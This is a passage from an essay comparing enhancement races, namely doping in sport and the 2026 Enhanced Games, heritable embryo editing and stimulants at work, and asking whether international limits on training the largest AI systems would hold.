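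An employer can also apply pressure openly. The US Air Force has offered its pilots dextroamphetamine for long missions. Taking it was officially voluntary, but the consent form warned that commanders could ground pilots who refused. Fekete thinks regulators should treat it as a problem of consent when an employer makes enhancement a condition of a job. Such a rule would have helped the pilots, but it wouldn't help the lawyer, because her firm has never asked her to take anything.

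### What the Enhanced Games showed

In May 2026, a company held a competition in Las Vegas that allowed performance-enhancing drugs. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, had promised to break world records and redefine human limits. The Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* reports that a giant screen at the event showed that 90.5 per cent of athletes were using testosterone and 78.6 per cent human growth hormone. These percentages apparently covered only the athletes taking drugs.

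Only one of the 22 events produced a time better than the world record, according to Bangor University (2026). The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat the 50-metre freestyle record by 0.07 seconds, wearing a suit that ordinary competitions don't allow. Three athletes who said they had taken no drugs won their events. The company lost nearly half its stock-market value within days.

This suggests that enhancement is less necessary for winning than its supporters and critics suppose, but the evidence is weak because few of the world's best athletes took part. Fred Kerley won the men's 100 metres without drugs in 9.97 seconds, much slower than the world record of 9.58. In an Olympic final, where hundredths of a second can separate the medals, a drug with a small effect might still decide who wins.

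The Games showed more about financial pressure. The swimmer Hunter Armstrong, an Olympic gold medallist, joined without taking drugs after his main sponsor dropped him and he could no longer pay his bills. "If I don't join Enhanced, I lose everything," he said in ESPN's *Olympic swimmer Hunter Armstrong to compete in Enhanced Games*. He won $375,000. In *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (Stewart, 2026), he said that eight members of the US national team, including world champions, had then asked him how to enter the next Games.

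World Aquatics, which governs international swimming, had anticipated this. In 2025 it barred anyone who supported, endorsed or took part in such an event from its competitions, according to the BBC's *World Aquatics to ban anyone from Enhanced Games*. The ban also covers coaches, officials and medical staff. D'Souza called it a way of "protecting a monopoly", and his company sued. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *USA Swimming, World Aquatics Beat Lawsuit by Legal-Doping Group* (2025).

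This ban is much easier to enforce than a ban on secret doping because the athletes compete on camera, but it applies only to events that World Aquatics runs. USA Swimming has no such rule, and in July Armstrong was on the entry list for the US national championships, according to SwimSwam's *Hunter Armstrong On Toyota U.S. Nationals Psych Sheet* (2026). He had taken 11 drug tests between March and June. The ban gives athletes who care more about the Olympics a strong reason to stay away from the Enhanced Games, but it may not deter those who can't pay their rent.

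Races to enhance are easier to stop in sport than in ordinary work because sport's governing bodies control the prize. They can take back a medal, and they can let enhanced athletes compete in a separate league without putting other athletes at a disadvantage. Law firms can't separate in this way. A firm whose lawyers take stimulants still competes for the same clients as a firm whose lawyers don't, and few clients will ask whether their lawyers are going without sleep.

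### Limits on editing embryos

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the gene *CCR5*. A third edited child was born the following year. A Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison.

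Detection worked badly. Several American scientists knew of He's plans, and some had urged him not to go ahead, but none warned the public. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* broke the news after finding the project in a register of clinical trials. A clinic needs only ordinary IVF equipment and a skilled embryologist to edit an embryo. The child looks like any other, and even a DNA test might not reveal the edit unless the tester knew where to look.

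Even so, the limits have held fairly well. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries, 75 of which banned using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. None expressly allowed it. China has since made it a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. In the United States, Congress has barred regulators from considering applications. In the seven years after He's announcement, nobody else reported such a birth, although the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he planned to try.

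It probably helped that the temptation was weak, since editing an embryo is risky and no known edit would make a child much cleverer. Scientists in the field also have a reason to restrain each other, because one injured child could turn the public against all their work. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. AI firms that fear a shared catastrophe have the same kind of motive to restrain each other.

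Companies are now testing these limits. Preventive, a start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, said in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited disease. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked at working in countries where embryo editing might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it wouldn't go ahead unless it could show that the method was safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. Once a method is safe enough to use against disease, it would be harder to stop parents from using it to give their children an advantage, and a single permissive country could serve patients from everywhere else.

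Enhancement might even become compulsory by law. Fekete thinks parents might have a duty to provide a method of enhancement if it became safe, reliable and widely available, and children needed it to lead lives of their own. Society could, in his view, enforce this duty as it enforces schooling. The duty wouldn't extend to choosing the child's personality or ambitions. But what children need to lead lives of their own depends partly on what other children have. Few people could read a thousand years ago, but a child who can't read today is at a great disadvantage.

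### Would limits on AI hold better?

The cases differ in how many people could break a limit, how easily others could find out, and how much a defector would gain.

| Practice | Who could defect | How others find out | What the defector gains | How well limits have held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early farming | Any band | They see the fields | Land and surviving children | There were none |
| Secret doping | Athletes, coaches, states | Tests, blood records, insiders | Medals and income | Partly |
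| Open doping | Athletes short of money | They watch the event | Prize money | Well, but only at some events |
| Stimulants for study or office work | Almost anyone | Rarely | Longer hours, little extra ability | Badly |
| Heritable editing | Clinics, companies, parents | Insiders, journalists | Very little yet | Well, with one known offender |
| The largest AI systems | A few firms and states | Data centres, chips, insiders | Possibly enormous | No binding international limit yet |

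A limit on training the largest AI systems would at first be easier to enforce in some ways than anti-doping rules. Inspectors would have to watch a few dozen companies instead of thousands of athletes, and a large data centre is much harder to hide than a syringe. These advantages may shrink as engineers find ways to train capable systems with less computing power, because more people could then break the limit and fewer of them would need a large data centre.

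The reward for cheating would be far greater. If secretly building a better AI is worth a hundred times as much as a medal, deterring it takes a correspondingly higher chance of detection or a larger penalty. Limits on embryo editing have held while defectors had little to gain, so they aren't much evidence that limits would hold for a technology that could decide which country is the most powerful.

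A government can fine firms in its own territory, close their data centres or imprison their managers, all without the firms' consent. States are harder to restrain, because nobody can take back a military advantage the way the International Olympic Committee could take back Russia's medals. Other states would have to rely on trade sanctions, control of chip supplies or the threat of force. After Sochi, it would also be unwise to rely on any state to inspect itself, so a treaty would need foreign inspectors and protection for people who report cheating.

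A general ban on workplace enhancement would be more like the rule at Duke, because millions of people could break it and almost none would be caught. Governments could instead limit what people use enhancement for. European law limits how long lorry drivers can drive, and a device in the cab records their hours. A driver who takes stimulants still has to stop at the limit, so inspectors don't need to test anyone's blood. Law firms already record their lawyers' hours to bill clients. If every firm had to cap those hours, a drug that kept a lawyer awake all night would no longer help her get promoted.
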